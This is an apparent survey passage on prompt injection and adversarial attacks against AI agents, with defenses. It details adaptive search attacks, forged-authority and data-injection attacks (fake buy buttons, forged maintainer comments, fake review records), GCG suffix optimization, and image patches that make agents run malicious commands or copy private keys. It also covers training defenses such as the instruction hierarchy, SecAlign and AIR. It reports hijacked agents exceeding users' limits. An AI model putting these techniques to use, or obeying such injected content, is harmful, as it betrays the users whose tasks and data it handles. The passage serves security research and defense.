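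These searches are cheap. Against GPT-5.5, the median successful attack took 29 tries and cost $1.44, although a few hard cases raised the averages to 164 tries and $8.64. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median was also 29 tries, at $0.91. These figures exclude failed searches, in which the attacker pays for up to 800 attempts.

### From orders to false records

*OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that early attackers edited Wikipedia articles to include direct instructions to AI agents, whereas OpenAI now compares the problem to social engineering against employees. Models have become good at recognizing the old "ignore your instructions" pattern, but not necessarily at resisting everything an attacker might want.

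*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a user who wants a public announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m. An attacker who can add to the planning notes could tell the model to print "HACKED" instead. The attacker could also ask for the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m., or with the organizer's private phone number included, and the result would look like the work the user asked for. Gong and colleagues built attacks of this second kind for ten language datasets and two agent benchmarks, and compared them with attacks whose goals were unrelated to the task.

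With three attempts per case, task-related attacks succeeded more often than unrelated ones on all seven models. In the language tasks, the success rate was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher for attacks that aimed at a wrong answer, and 1.7 to 17.3 points higher for attacks that aimed at a harmful result. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, unrelated attacks succeeded in 3.2% of cases and wrong-answer attacks in 36.7%. The task-related attacks had an advantage because the model that wrote them saw a correct reference answer, which a real attacker would have to guess.

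Frontier agents show the same tendency on DTaP-Bench, the collection of prewritten injections. When Chen and colleagues looked only at cases where the injection was close in meaning to the user's task, GPT-5.5's failure rate rose from 20.8% to 27.2%, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 2.2% to 4.4%.

An attacker can go further and make the action look authorized. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The request is ordinary, but the approval may be false. They analyze such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by its sender, receiver, subject and type, and by the conditions that permit it. The attacker gives false information about one of these that, if true, would make the action proper. A search loop built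 on this idea succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of static attacks.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can solve this. An agent that accepts claims of approval will accept forged ones, and an agent that rejects them will block refunds that the department head did approve. The argument is informal, and it depends on the agent being unable to check the approval, for example by looking it up in the company's own records.

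False authority also matters less when the model already often exceeds the user's limits. In the same paper, a user asked Llama-3.3-70B only to summarize emails, which came in pairs that differed by one clause. The model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed prior authorization and to 49.8% of those that merely said a reply would be fine, so most of its mistakes did not depend on forged approval.

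The last step is to remove the request altogether. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide what an agent reads into trusted data D<sub>T</sub>, such as the sender's address that the email service fills in, and untrusted data D<sub>U</sub>, such as the body of the message. I is the set of instructions from the developer and user, D<sub>A</sub> is the attacker's text, and ‖ means that one text is embedded in another. In an ordinary injection the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the instructions:

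LLM(I, (D<sub>T</sub>, D<sub>U</sub> ‖ D<sub>A</sub>)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D<sub>A</sub>, (D<sub>T</sub>, D<sub>U</sub>)).

In agent data injection it behaves as if the text were part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, (D<sub>T</sub>, D<sub>U</sub> ‖ D<sub>A</sub>)) ≈ LLM(I, (D<sub>T</sub> ‖ D<sub>A</sub>, D<sub>U</sub>)).

The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with facts that the attacker has made up.

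In the clearest example, a browsing agent on a shopping site reads a simplified copy of the page in which every button has a number. The attacker posts a product review containing text that looks like a "read more" button but has the number of the real purchase button. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to open the rest of that review, and the software presses "Buy Now". Choi and colleagues made this work on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click, but its message didn't identify the button. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

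The team forged a comment on GitHub to attack the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The user had told the agent to apply a fix from one of the project's maintainers. The attacker's comment contained what looked like a second comment, from a maintainer, recommending a command that would run the attacker's code. The forged comment does contain something like an instruction, but the user had already authorized the agent to follow maintainers, and only the author's name was false. In another attack, a contributor's description of new code included a fake record of the agent inspecting it. The agent concluded that the review was done and merged code it had never read.

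These attacks were demonstrations, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. But attackers have already used GitHub to gain access, as in the incident with the crafted issue title.

Forged records can work even when they are malformed. Many tools put backslashes before quotation marks in untrusted text so that other software won't treat them as the end of a field, but language models often do so anyway. Across six models, forged boundaries succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of tests on JSON, a common data format, and in 33.3–100% of tests on web pages. Against agents with recent defenses, ordinary instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while data injections succeeded up to 50% of the time.

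### How exposed are current models?

Chen and colleagues collected adaptive results on AgentDojo for a range of models, and the spread is very wide.

| Model | Cases lost | Reasoning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | Medium | Genetic search, up to 800 attempts, 80 cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | Low | Genetic search, up to 800 attempts, 80 cases |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0% | None | Earlier published adaptive attack |
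| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | High | Earlier published adaptive attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | None | Banking tasks, several attack methods combined |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | None | Banking tasks, several attack methods combined |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | On | Banking tasks, several attack methods combined |

Only the first two rows come from Chen and colleagues' attacks. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro come from *The Attacker Moves Second*. The last three come from a different team, which counted a case as lost if any attack by a trained attacker model, an automated search or a human succeeded. It used Banking tasks, which the 80-case set leaves out. So the table doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 is safer than Claude Opus 4.7.

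The drop in successful attacks from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 looks like real progress, though one model ran without reasoning and the other with it. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 9 of 80 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 20%. AgentDojo's static attack succeeded in no cases against GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's own tests point to further improvement since Opus 4.7. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest score yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied's summary of that card (2026) puts the success rate of adaptive attacks in coding at 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The risk depends on what the 0.41% is a share of. If it is the rate per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed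 at least once about 56% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that injection resistance improved more than any other part of its agent safety tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports less even results for GPT-5.6, with low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat and higher ones when they came through tools.

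A model can do well on standard injection tests and still have serious weaknesses. Claude Opus 5 resisted every static AgentDojo attack in Chen and colleagues' tests and all but 2.2% of attacks on DTaP-Bench, yet in Edelman and colleagues' more permissive setup it followed a forged user about as often as a real one. A review of the next system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes better resistance to indirect injection but says a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1 is that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization. That finding comes from a general audit of the model's behavior, not an injection test, but a forged approval in an email exploits the same weakness.

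## How does an input with no readable message hijack an agent, and how well does it work?

The garbled calendar entry that hijacked Qwen3-4B was made with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a jailbreak. The jailbreak left the user's harmful question intact and appended a short string of tokens to it. GCG searched for the string that made the model most likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the question, because a model that has begun this way usually goes on to answer. The target included the restatement because a search for "Sure" alone could settle on a suffix like "Nevermind, tell me a joke", which would lead the model to answer a different request.

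### Swapping one token at a time

If x<sub>1:n</sub> is the whole input and x\*<sub>n+1:n+H</sub> is the target sentence, H tokens long, GCG minimizes the loss

L(x<sub>1:n</sub>) = −log p(x\*<sub>n+1:n+H</sub> | x<sub>1:n</sub>)

over the attacker's tokens only. This is the same as maximizing the probability of the target output. With V tokens in the vocabulary and m positions to fill, there are V<sup>m</sup> possible strings, far too many to try.

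GCG uses a gradient to narrow the choice of tokens. It represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient of the loss with respect to this vector roughly estimates how the loss would change if each vocabulary token took that position. The algorithm keeps the k most promising tokens for each position and draws B single-token swaps at random from that pool. It runs the model on each swap to get the true loss, makes the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the process.

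The true loss is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is not small. Details of the search method also affect how often it succeeds. On the open model Vicuna, GCG produced the exact target string for 88 of 100 harmful requests. AutoPrompt, an older method that differs mainly in choosing one position in advance and testing swaps only there, succeeded 25% of the time.

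A single suffix can also work on many requests. To find such a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues sum the gradients over several requests and add a new request whenever the suffix succeeds on all the current ones.

### What the suffix does inside the model

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) investigated why some suffixes work on many requests. They mostly studied the small open model Gemma2-2B. They generated 1,200 suffixes, each optimized on a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

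Ben-Tov and colleagues' explanation of how the suffix works involves attention, the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Just before it answers, a model processes a few chat-template tokens that open the assistant's turn. These tokens are the same in every conversation, but they collect information about everything that came before, and the first word of the reply depends on that information. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of the jailbreaks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped a jailbreak only occasionally. They also copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

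To measure how far a suffix crowds out everything else, they take the total attention output Y at the last template token in a given layer and split it into the parts Y<sub>i</sub> that come from each earlier token i. The dominance of a stretch of text T is then

D(T) = ⟨Σ<sub>i∈T</sub> Y<sub>i</sub>, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²,

and the values for all tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the share of the harmful request itself fell to almost nothing in the later layers. Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in layer 20.

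A correlation of 0.55 leaves a lot unexplained, but Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested the effects of strengthening and weakening attention. When they rewarded attention to the suffix during the search, the share of requests on which the average suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. The gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B was small (35.1% to 38.6%). When they weakened the strongest 1% of attention links between the user's text and the template tokens, the success rate dropped from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, while scores on general benchmarks fell by about two points at most.

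These were all jailbreaks on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and hijacking an agent may not work the same way. A jailbreak prompt contains one request, while the calendar agent's input contained both the user's question and the attacker's order. The optimized tokens would have to suppress the question's influence without suppressing the order's. The model also had to copy an email address exactly from the order, which it would be unlikely to do if the order had lost all influence.

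### In agents, the request usually stays readable

Most GCG injections on agents are hybrid attacks, in which optimized tokens surround a plain request, as in the calendar entry from Hofer and colleagues. *Imprompter* is an exception.

The position of the optimized tokens had a large effect on the attack's success rate. In AgentDojo's Workspace domain, Hofer and colleagues succeeded about 14% of the time when they split 30 tokens between the text before and after the request, about 8% when they put them all before it, and 3% when they put them all after it, as the original jailbreak did.

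Hofer and colleagues also succeeded more often when they tried to make the model write a sentence agreeing to the request, such as "I will delete all files in the directory", than when they tried to make it write the exact tool call (about 13% against 5%). After agreeing, the model writes the tool call on its own, so the attack relies on the agent's ability to use its tools.

Hofer and colleagues also restricted the search to strings likely to reach the agent intact. The agent receives the string as text, and its software splits that text into tokens again, sometimes differently from the way the search had them. They therefore rejected every candidate whose tokens changed when converted to text and back. They also allowed only ordinary printable characters, since others might not get through the data formats that tools use.

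Part of a hybrid attack's success comes from its readable request. On Qwen3-4B, a bare imperative with no optimized tokens succeeded about 25% of the time in the Slack domain and 20% in Banking, but almost never in Workspace or Travel. Its average was roughly 11%, compared with 24.1% for the best GCG injections. Random characters around the request did significantly worse than optimized ones, so the optimization also contributed. But the experiment measures only how much meaningless tokens help a readable command. The clearest evidence of what they can do without one comes from images.

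### Pixels are easier to adjust than words

A model receives an image as a grid of numbers from 0 to 255, which give the brightness of each pixel's three color channels. An attacker can change these numbers slightly, and the gradient predicts the effect of small changes well. The standard method, projected gradient descent, computes the gradient for every pixel the attacker controls and shifts all their values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then pulls any value that exceeds the perturbation budget back within it, rounds to whole levels and repeats. Each step can change all 1,050,000 values in a patch of 700 by 500 pixels, whereas GCG changes one token per step.

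*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) compared the two searches on LLaVA, an early open model that accepts images and text. The first goal was to make the model answer any question with a fixed sentence that sends the user to a malicious website. Images succeeded 94–100% of the time when the limit on changes to each pixel value was at least 4 of the 255 levels. GCG, which could choose 32 tokens, succeeded 13.5% of the time. The second goal was a tool call that emails the user's text to the attacker. Images succeeded 73–96% of the time under the same limits, and GCG never succeeded.

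Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted only exact matches. Most of the GCG replies contained the target sentence followed by a few wrong tokens. In jailbreaks, where any helpful answer counts as a success, GCG scored 82% and the images 76–92%. So images had the greatest advantage when the attacker needed exact output, which a hijacker usually needs to trigger a particular tool call.

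Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, applied the method to agents that operate a Windows desktop from screenshots. Their patches covered about a seventh of the screen, as part of the wallpaper or as a picture in a social media post. The patches made Llama 3.2 Vision write a complete malicious program, up to 52 tokens long, which the agent's software would then run. A patch optimized on one screenshot never worked on another. Patches optimized on 12 tasks and 12 screenshots at once worked on new tasks and screenshots every time if the model always chose its most likely token, and 75–90% of the time with ordinary random sampling.

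### From the model's output to a changed file

A malicious command that a model writes does damage only if the agent's software recognizes it as an action and the action works on the computer. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured these stages separately for agents running on five small open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters.

They placed a patch of 700 by 500 pixels on a web page, about a sixth of the area of a 1920 by 1080 screen. Each channel of each pixel could differ from the original image by up to 0.1255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 32 of 255 levels. This limit is eight times the smallest that worked in *Image Hijacks*, so an attentive person might notice that the picture looks odd, but not what it is meant to do. They optimized each patch for up to 9,000 steps on the same model it would attack.

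Liu and colleagues tested 15 attack goals, such as copying the user's private login key to a folder, adding a line to a configuration file, deleting a directory of course notes and stopping the VPN service. They combined each goal with two web pages and four harmless user tasks, which made 120 cases per model and 600 in total. They controlled both pages, which were a GitHub project page and a copy of a Chinese programming blog.

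| Model | Target string in the output | Software parsed the intended action | Computer's state changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

In one successful run, the user had asked the agent to help install a program called tmux. The agent looked at the page, opened a terminal with a keyboard shortcut and typed the attacker's command, which copied a file into the attacker's folder. Then it went back to installing tmux. A user who checked only whether the installation had worked would not have noticed the attack.

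The three overall figures measure different things, and citing only the 84.5% would badly overstate the danger. UI-TARS produced the target string every time but never did any harm, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated the same action. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting, and Aguvis often produced explanations or broken fragments of commands. The 20.3% average also depends heavily on Qwen3.5-4B, which accounts for 67 of the 122 full successes. The rate for the other four models together is 11.5%.

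Part of the drop between the first two columns may come from the move to a live browser rather than from the agent's software, because rendering, cropping and compression alter the patch before the model receives it. That explanation holds if the target-string rate was measured offline, but *AgentHijack* describes it as an offline measurement in one passage and as a result of the online cases in another.

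The set-up helped the attacker in two other ways. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal and write something, so the attack only had to change what it wrote. If the task needed no terminal, the agent would have to do something much more out of place. File theft also counted as a success once a copy appeared in a folder on the same computer, though the attacker would still have to get that copy off the machine.

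The greatest weakness of these patches was their dependence on position. In a control test, a patch produced the target string in 11 of 12 attempts at its training position. When Liu and colleagues moved it to eight nearby positions, with 12 attempts at each, it failed in all 96. On a real web page, an advertisement or a longer headline could shift an image by that much.

### Attacks that survive a change of layout

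Later work suggests that this weakness comes from how Liu and colleagues trained their patches, not from a general limit on images. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies browser agents that label every clickable element. The model writes something like "Click [21]", and the software clicks the element with that label. The same product may have a different position and label on the next visit, so an image optimized to produce "21" would then make the agent click something else.

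Han and colleagues therefore rebuilt the page many times during the optimization. They put the attacker's image in different slots, changed the products around it, and targeted whichever label the attacker's product then had. They also traced the agent's code to find which words of the model's output determine the click, and optimized only those. The resulting images caused the intended click 91.9% of the time on average, across 2,250 tasks and six models. The best earlier attack succeeded 17.4% of the time under the same criterion.

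This figure is not comparable with the 20.3% for *AgentHijack*, because a shopping agent has to click on some product anyway and the attacker only needs it to choose a particular one, whereas nothing in an ordinary task leads an agent toward copying a private key. A wrong click can still cost the user money, and it would leave no suspicious command in the log.

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, reached a similar result with a smaller budget of 8 levels per channel. Their method also provides a link to the work on suffixes. Instead of aiming at a particular output, they maximize the share of the model's visual attention that goes to the attacker's product photo:

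log( Ψ(t, P) / Ψ(t, V) ),

where Ψ(t, P) is the attention that output token t pays to the photo and Ψ(t, V) is the attention it pays to the whole screenshot. They average this over many positions and many sets of competing products. In a mock shop with five products, agents chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time, against 20% for an unaltered photo. On Qwen3-VL, in one typical configuration, the attention method reached 93.3%, while optimizing for the desired response directly reached 60.2%.

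Ben-Tov and colleagues found strong attention capture in suffixes that had not been optimized for it. Seip and Hein produced a working attack by optimizing almost solely for attention capture. These results make it a plausible common mechanism for attacks with no readable message, though they don't prove that every such attack needs it.

### Readable and optimized attacks on the same tasks

For text, the most direct comparison comes from Hofer and colleagues, who ran GCG and the search-based attack TAP on the same 80 pairs of user task and attack goal. With injections optimized over many tasks, TAP hijacked Qwen3-4B in 45.2% of runs and GCG in 24.1%. In this condition, both methods wrapped text around a fixed request, so the main difference was whether the wrapper was readable. TAP was also faster, taking about 2.4 hours per optimization, compared with 21.9 hours for GCG on a high-end graphics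 processor.

So an attacker with full access to the weights did worse than one who could only send text and read the replies. Hofer and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimization. The loss changes so erratically from one string to the next that a search guided by local information fails, at least with the computing time they had. Their best evidence is an experiment in which they ignored the gradient and proposed replacement tokens at random. In Slack and Workspace, random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%, which suggests that the gradient contained little useful information about token swaps.

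*Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents* (Hofer, 2025), an earlier account of the same project, reports 25.2% for GCG and emphasizes a different cause, the gap between the conditions during optimization and those in the real run. The two explanations are compatible. GCG optimizes the probability of a single sentence of agreement, and a string that barely achieves this may stop working when the agent has to continue and call a tool.

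A third explanation, which the paper's results support, is that GPT-5 wrote TAP's injections and was far more capable than the model under attack. When Hofer and colleagues replaced it with the smaller GPT-5-mini, TAP's success rate on many tasks at once fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's. For injections tailored to one known task, the rate fell only from 44.6% to 36.6%, still ahead of GCG's 23.0%. TAP's wrappers could also run to hundreds of characters, while GCG had 30 tokens. The comparison therefore shows that a capable model is better at writing injections than GCG is at assembling them, but not that readable wrappers are always stronger than meaningless ones. In Workspace, the multi-task version of GCG did at least as well as TAP.

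With images, the order is reversed, and the perturbation works better than readable text. Seip and Hein also tested writing text on the product photo. On three models, the text led agents to choose the product 20–55% of the time, depending on the configuration, while the near-invisible perturbation did so 78–99% of the time. The text was at a disadvantage because it was written without using the model's weights. Still, the result fits Hofer and colleagues' explanation that GCG does poorly on text because tokens are discrete, a problem that an attack on pixels should not have.

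For an agent with downloadable weights, the more dangerous kind of attack thus depends on the agent's inputs. If the agent reads only text, a readable injection currently takes less effort and succeeds more often. This holds for undefended models such as Qwen3-4B, but training against readable injections could change which attack works better. If the agent looks at screenshots, an attacker with the weights can probably do better by perturbing pixels.

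### Does the attack work on a model the attacker doesn't have?

Outsiders can't compute a closed model's gradients. An attacker can try random token swaps instead, but still needs the probability of the target sentence to decide which swap to keep. An attacker who sees only text replies has to optimize the input on another model and hope that it also works on the closed one.

Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on several open models together, then tested them on other models. They reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suspected that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. These results are from 2023 and are for jailbreaks, not agent hijacking.

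These attacks work far less well on agents. Hofer and colleagues took GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models.

| Target model | Injections for one task | Injections for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
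| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The rates on the source model are higher than 24.1% because the test left out cases in which GCG had never succeeded. Transfer seems to depend on whether two models share an architecture and training data, not on size alone. Qwen3-235B is almost 60 times as large as the source model and still followed a quarter of the injections. Hofer and colleagues used only one source model, and using several unrelated ones might have improved transfer.

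Even TAP, which can search directly on the closed model, succeeded in only 4.7% of runs on GPT-5. But with four separate optimizations, at least one attack worked on 30% of the task pairs. GPT-5 mostly ignored fake orders from administrators and often replied to injections by requesting more details. The injections that worked resembled content that would normally appear in the task, such as a bill with payment instructions. A search over sentences can use the agent's replies to find such disguises, but a meaningless string can't be made to look like a bill.

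Commands hidden in images transfer even less well. Bailey and colleagues optimized one image on two models together. Those models produced the target sentence in 99.8% and 80.6% of cases, but a third model never did. Aichberger and colleagues optimized a patch on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision at once, but it failed on a fourth version. In both experiments, the target output became slightly more likely on the new model, but not nearly enough to appear.

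The newer attacks on shopping agents do somewhat better. Han and colleagues report some success on models that played no part in the optimization. Seip and Hein's photos also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models they had attacked. This weakness is realistic because many companies build their agents by fine-tuning an open model, which an attacker can download even if the company keeps its own weights secret.

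One kind of image attack reliably works on closed models, and it changes what the model sees, not what it is told to do. *Image Hijacks* had already distinguished altering the data in an image from hiding instructions in it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images optimized on several public versions of CLIP, a model that converts pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. One was a portrait of a woman, altered so that its numbers would match those for a man. Claude Opus 4.6 insisted that the original and altered portraits showed different people. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a dog as a picture of tools.

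Neither experiment hijacked an agent. But this kind of attack would give false information to an agent that judges a product, a receipt or an identity document by its picture, much as a forged record would. The attacker can't control the agent's exact action this way, but the attack can work on models whose weights are secret.

Images that have to work under many conditions also tend to contain more recognizable content. One of the altered pictures in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* contains a visible figure with a cigarette and legible pieces of the words "Elon", "is" and "smoke". Bailey and colleagues noticed recognizable objects and text in patches that had to work at any position, and these patches also withstood added noise and compression better than others. *MIRAGE* (2026), which presents another image attack on web agents, states as a general rule that attackers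 have to trade off transfer against stealth, though partly to justify its own limited transfer.

A similar tendency may exist in text. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) describes a jailbreak that optimizes its prompts while keeping them coherent, and the strongest version succeeded 18.67% of the time on GPT-5. Every earlier attack in the same test scored 0%, including readable ones such as PAIR and TAP, so coherent wording alone was not enough.

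## Does teaching a model whom to obey stop either attack?

Models confuse a stranger's text with the user's partly because ordinary training rarely gives them a reason to tell the two apart. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models on conversations where the right answer depends on who is speaking. They called the underlying rule an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the original order as the system message first, then the user's message, then tool output. OpenAI later placed the developer between the system and the user.

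Guo and colleagues write the rule in terms of sets. The instructions from each role i allow some set of responses, C<sub>i</sub>. Starting with B<sub>0</sub>, the set of all possible responses, one works down the ranks:

B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub> if the two sets share at least one response, and B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise.

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model can't obey both, so it should ignore the user's request. If the user asks for a poem about PINs, the model can write one without violating the system message.

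Taken literally, this rule leaves a gap for agents. The fake order in the calendar conflicted with the user's request because it told the model to abandon the question. Another injection could ask the model to answer the question and also email a stranger, and the model could then satisfy both the user and the attacker. Training can close this gap. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained models to ignore requests for unrelated tasks as well as opposing ones. Three open defenses, StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, use a simpler rule, under which the model never follows an instruction it finds in data.

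### One input, two answers

StruQ, the oldest of the three, reserves special tokens that mark where the user's instruction ends and the data begins. A filter deletes those tokens from any outside text, so an attacker can't forge them (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025, *May I have your Attention?*). The developers then fine-tune a model (train it further) on clean examples and on examples with an injection in the data, each paired with the correct answer for the model to imitate.

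SecAlign keeps the markers but adds a wrong answer to each example, so the model learns from a comparison. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, also gives untrusted data a message role of its own. Chen and colleagues print a training example that follows the same plan:

- **Injected input.** The user asks for a program that finds all the prime numbers in a given range. The data says that the range is 4 to 20, and an injection in the data asks for an anagram of the word "fire".
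- **Desirable response.** The model writes the program.
- **Undesirable response.** The model replies that the anagram is "rife".

Meta-SecAlign picks another example at random from the same collection, wraps its request in a fixed template, and injects it at the beginning or end of the data. In the printed example, an attacking model had also made the request more persuasive. The undefended model produces the desirable response from the clean input and the undesirable one by answering the other example's request as though a user had made it. The resulting collection contains single questions and answers with no tool calls, so any protection for agents has to come from generalization.

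SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

L = −log σ( β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y<sub>w</sub> | x)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x) / π<sub>0</sub>(y<sub>l</sub> | x)] ).

Here x is the injected input, y<sub>w</sub> the desirable response and y<sub>l</sub> the undesirable one. π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability of a response under the model in training, and π<sub>0</sub> is its probability under the undefended model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first fraction measures how much more likely the program has become since training began, and the second does the same for the anagram. The loss falls as the first fraction grows relative to the second.

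At the start of training, both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the program by 10 and lowers that of the anagram by 20, the loss drops to about 0.05 with β = 0.1, the setting Chen and colleagues used. The example then changes the weights about a tenth as strongly as it did at the start. A model that has mastered the fixed templates therefore learns little more from them. Chen and colleagues also object to using the insecure original model as the reference, and their own method, SecPO, changes this.

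In tests of Meta-SecAlign, the training stopped fixed readable attacks in nearly all cases, but adaptive attacks still succeeded in most. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and SEP, a benchmark that plants stray instructions in data. At least one of six fixed attacks succeeded in 98.1% of cases before the training and in 1.8% afterwards. Against the trained model, two adaptive search-based attacks with up to 800 attempts per case succeeded in 89.1% and 84.6% of cases. An attacking model that had practiced on the trained model succeeded in 95.1% with only ten attempts per case.

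On AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign mostly made attacks more expensive. The adaptive attack on Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 78.8% of the time with the defense, barely below the 81.3% without it, but the median cost of a successful attack rose from $0.43 to $2.56. The higher cost might deter someone attacking at random, but not someone with a particular victim in mind.

### Marking privilege in every layer

A reserved token marks the edge of the data only at the input, so the model has to carry that information through dozens of layers. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that this limits how well the later layers can use the information. Their method, AIR, repeats the signal in every layer.

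Each token i gets a privilege level k<sub>i</sub>, with one level for system and user instructions, one for data and one for the model's own response. Each layer j has a small table S<sub>j</sub> that contains one trainable vector per level. The layer adds the matching vector to its internal representation of the token, x<sub>ij</sub>:

x′<sub>ij</sub> = x<sub>ij</sub> + S<sub>j</sub>[k<sub>i</sub>].

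Every word of a calendar entry would carry a "data" mark at every stage. These marks add about 0.4 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, an increase of 0.005%.

Kariyappa and Suh compared AIR with boundary markers and with an earlier method that marks every token but only at the input. They gave all the models the same training data and attacked them with GCG, the gradient-based search for meaningless tokens. The attacker could choose 100 tokens in front of a readable command to print "hacked!". These are the success rates after DPO training:

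| Model | No defensive training | Boundary markers | Every token, input only | Every token, every layer (AIR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.5% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Fixed, readable attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time on the defended models in this table. The same attacks never exceeded 3.8% on the models without defensive training, so there was little room to measure an improvement. The GCG results are more informative. Defensive training made the models much harder to attack with optimized tokens, even though the training data contained no such tokens and only two plain kinds of injection.

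It is less certain how much AIR itself helps. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the attack success rate by a factor of only 1.4 compared with the next-best method, though the paper's abstract gives a minimum of 1.6. GCG ran for 200 steps against these models, while 500 is common, and Kariyappa and Suh did not design an attack that takes the added vectors into account. They also tested single questions, not agents.

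### Training against an attacker that adapts

SecAlign and AIR both train on injections fixed in advance. For IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write new attacks throughout training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and a score determines which become more likely.

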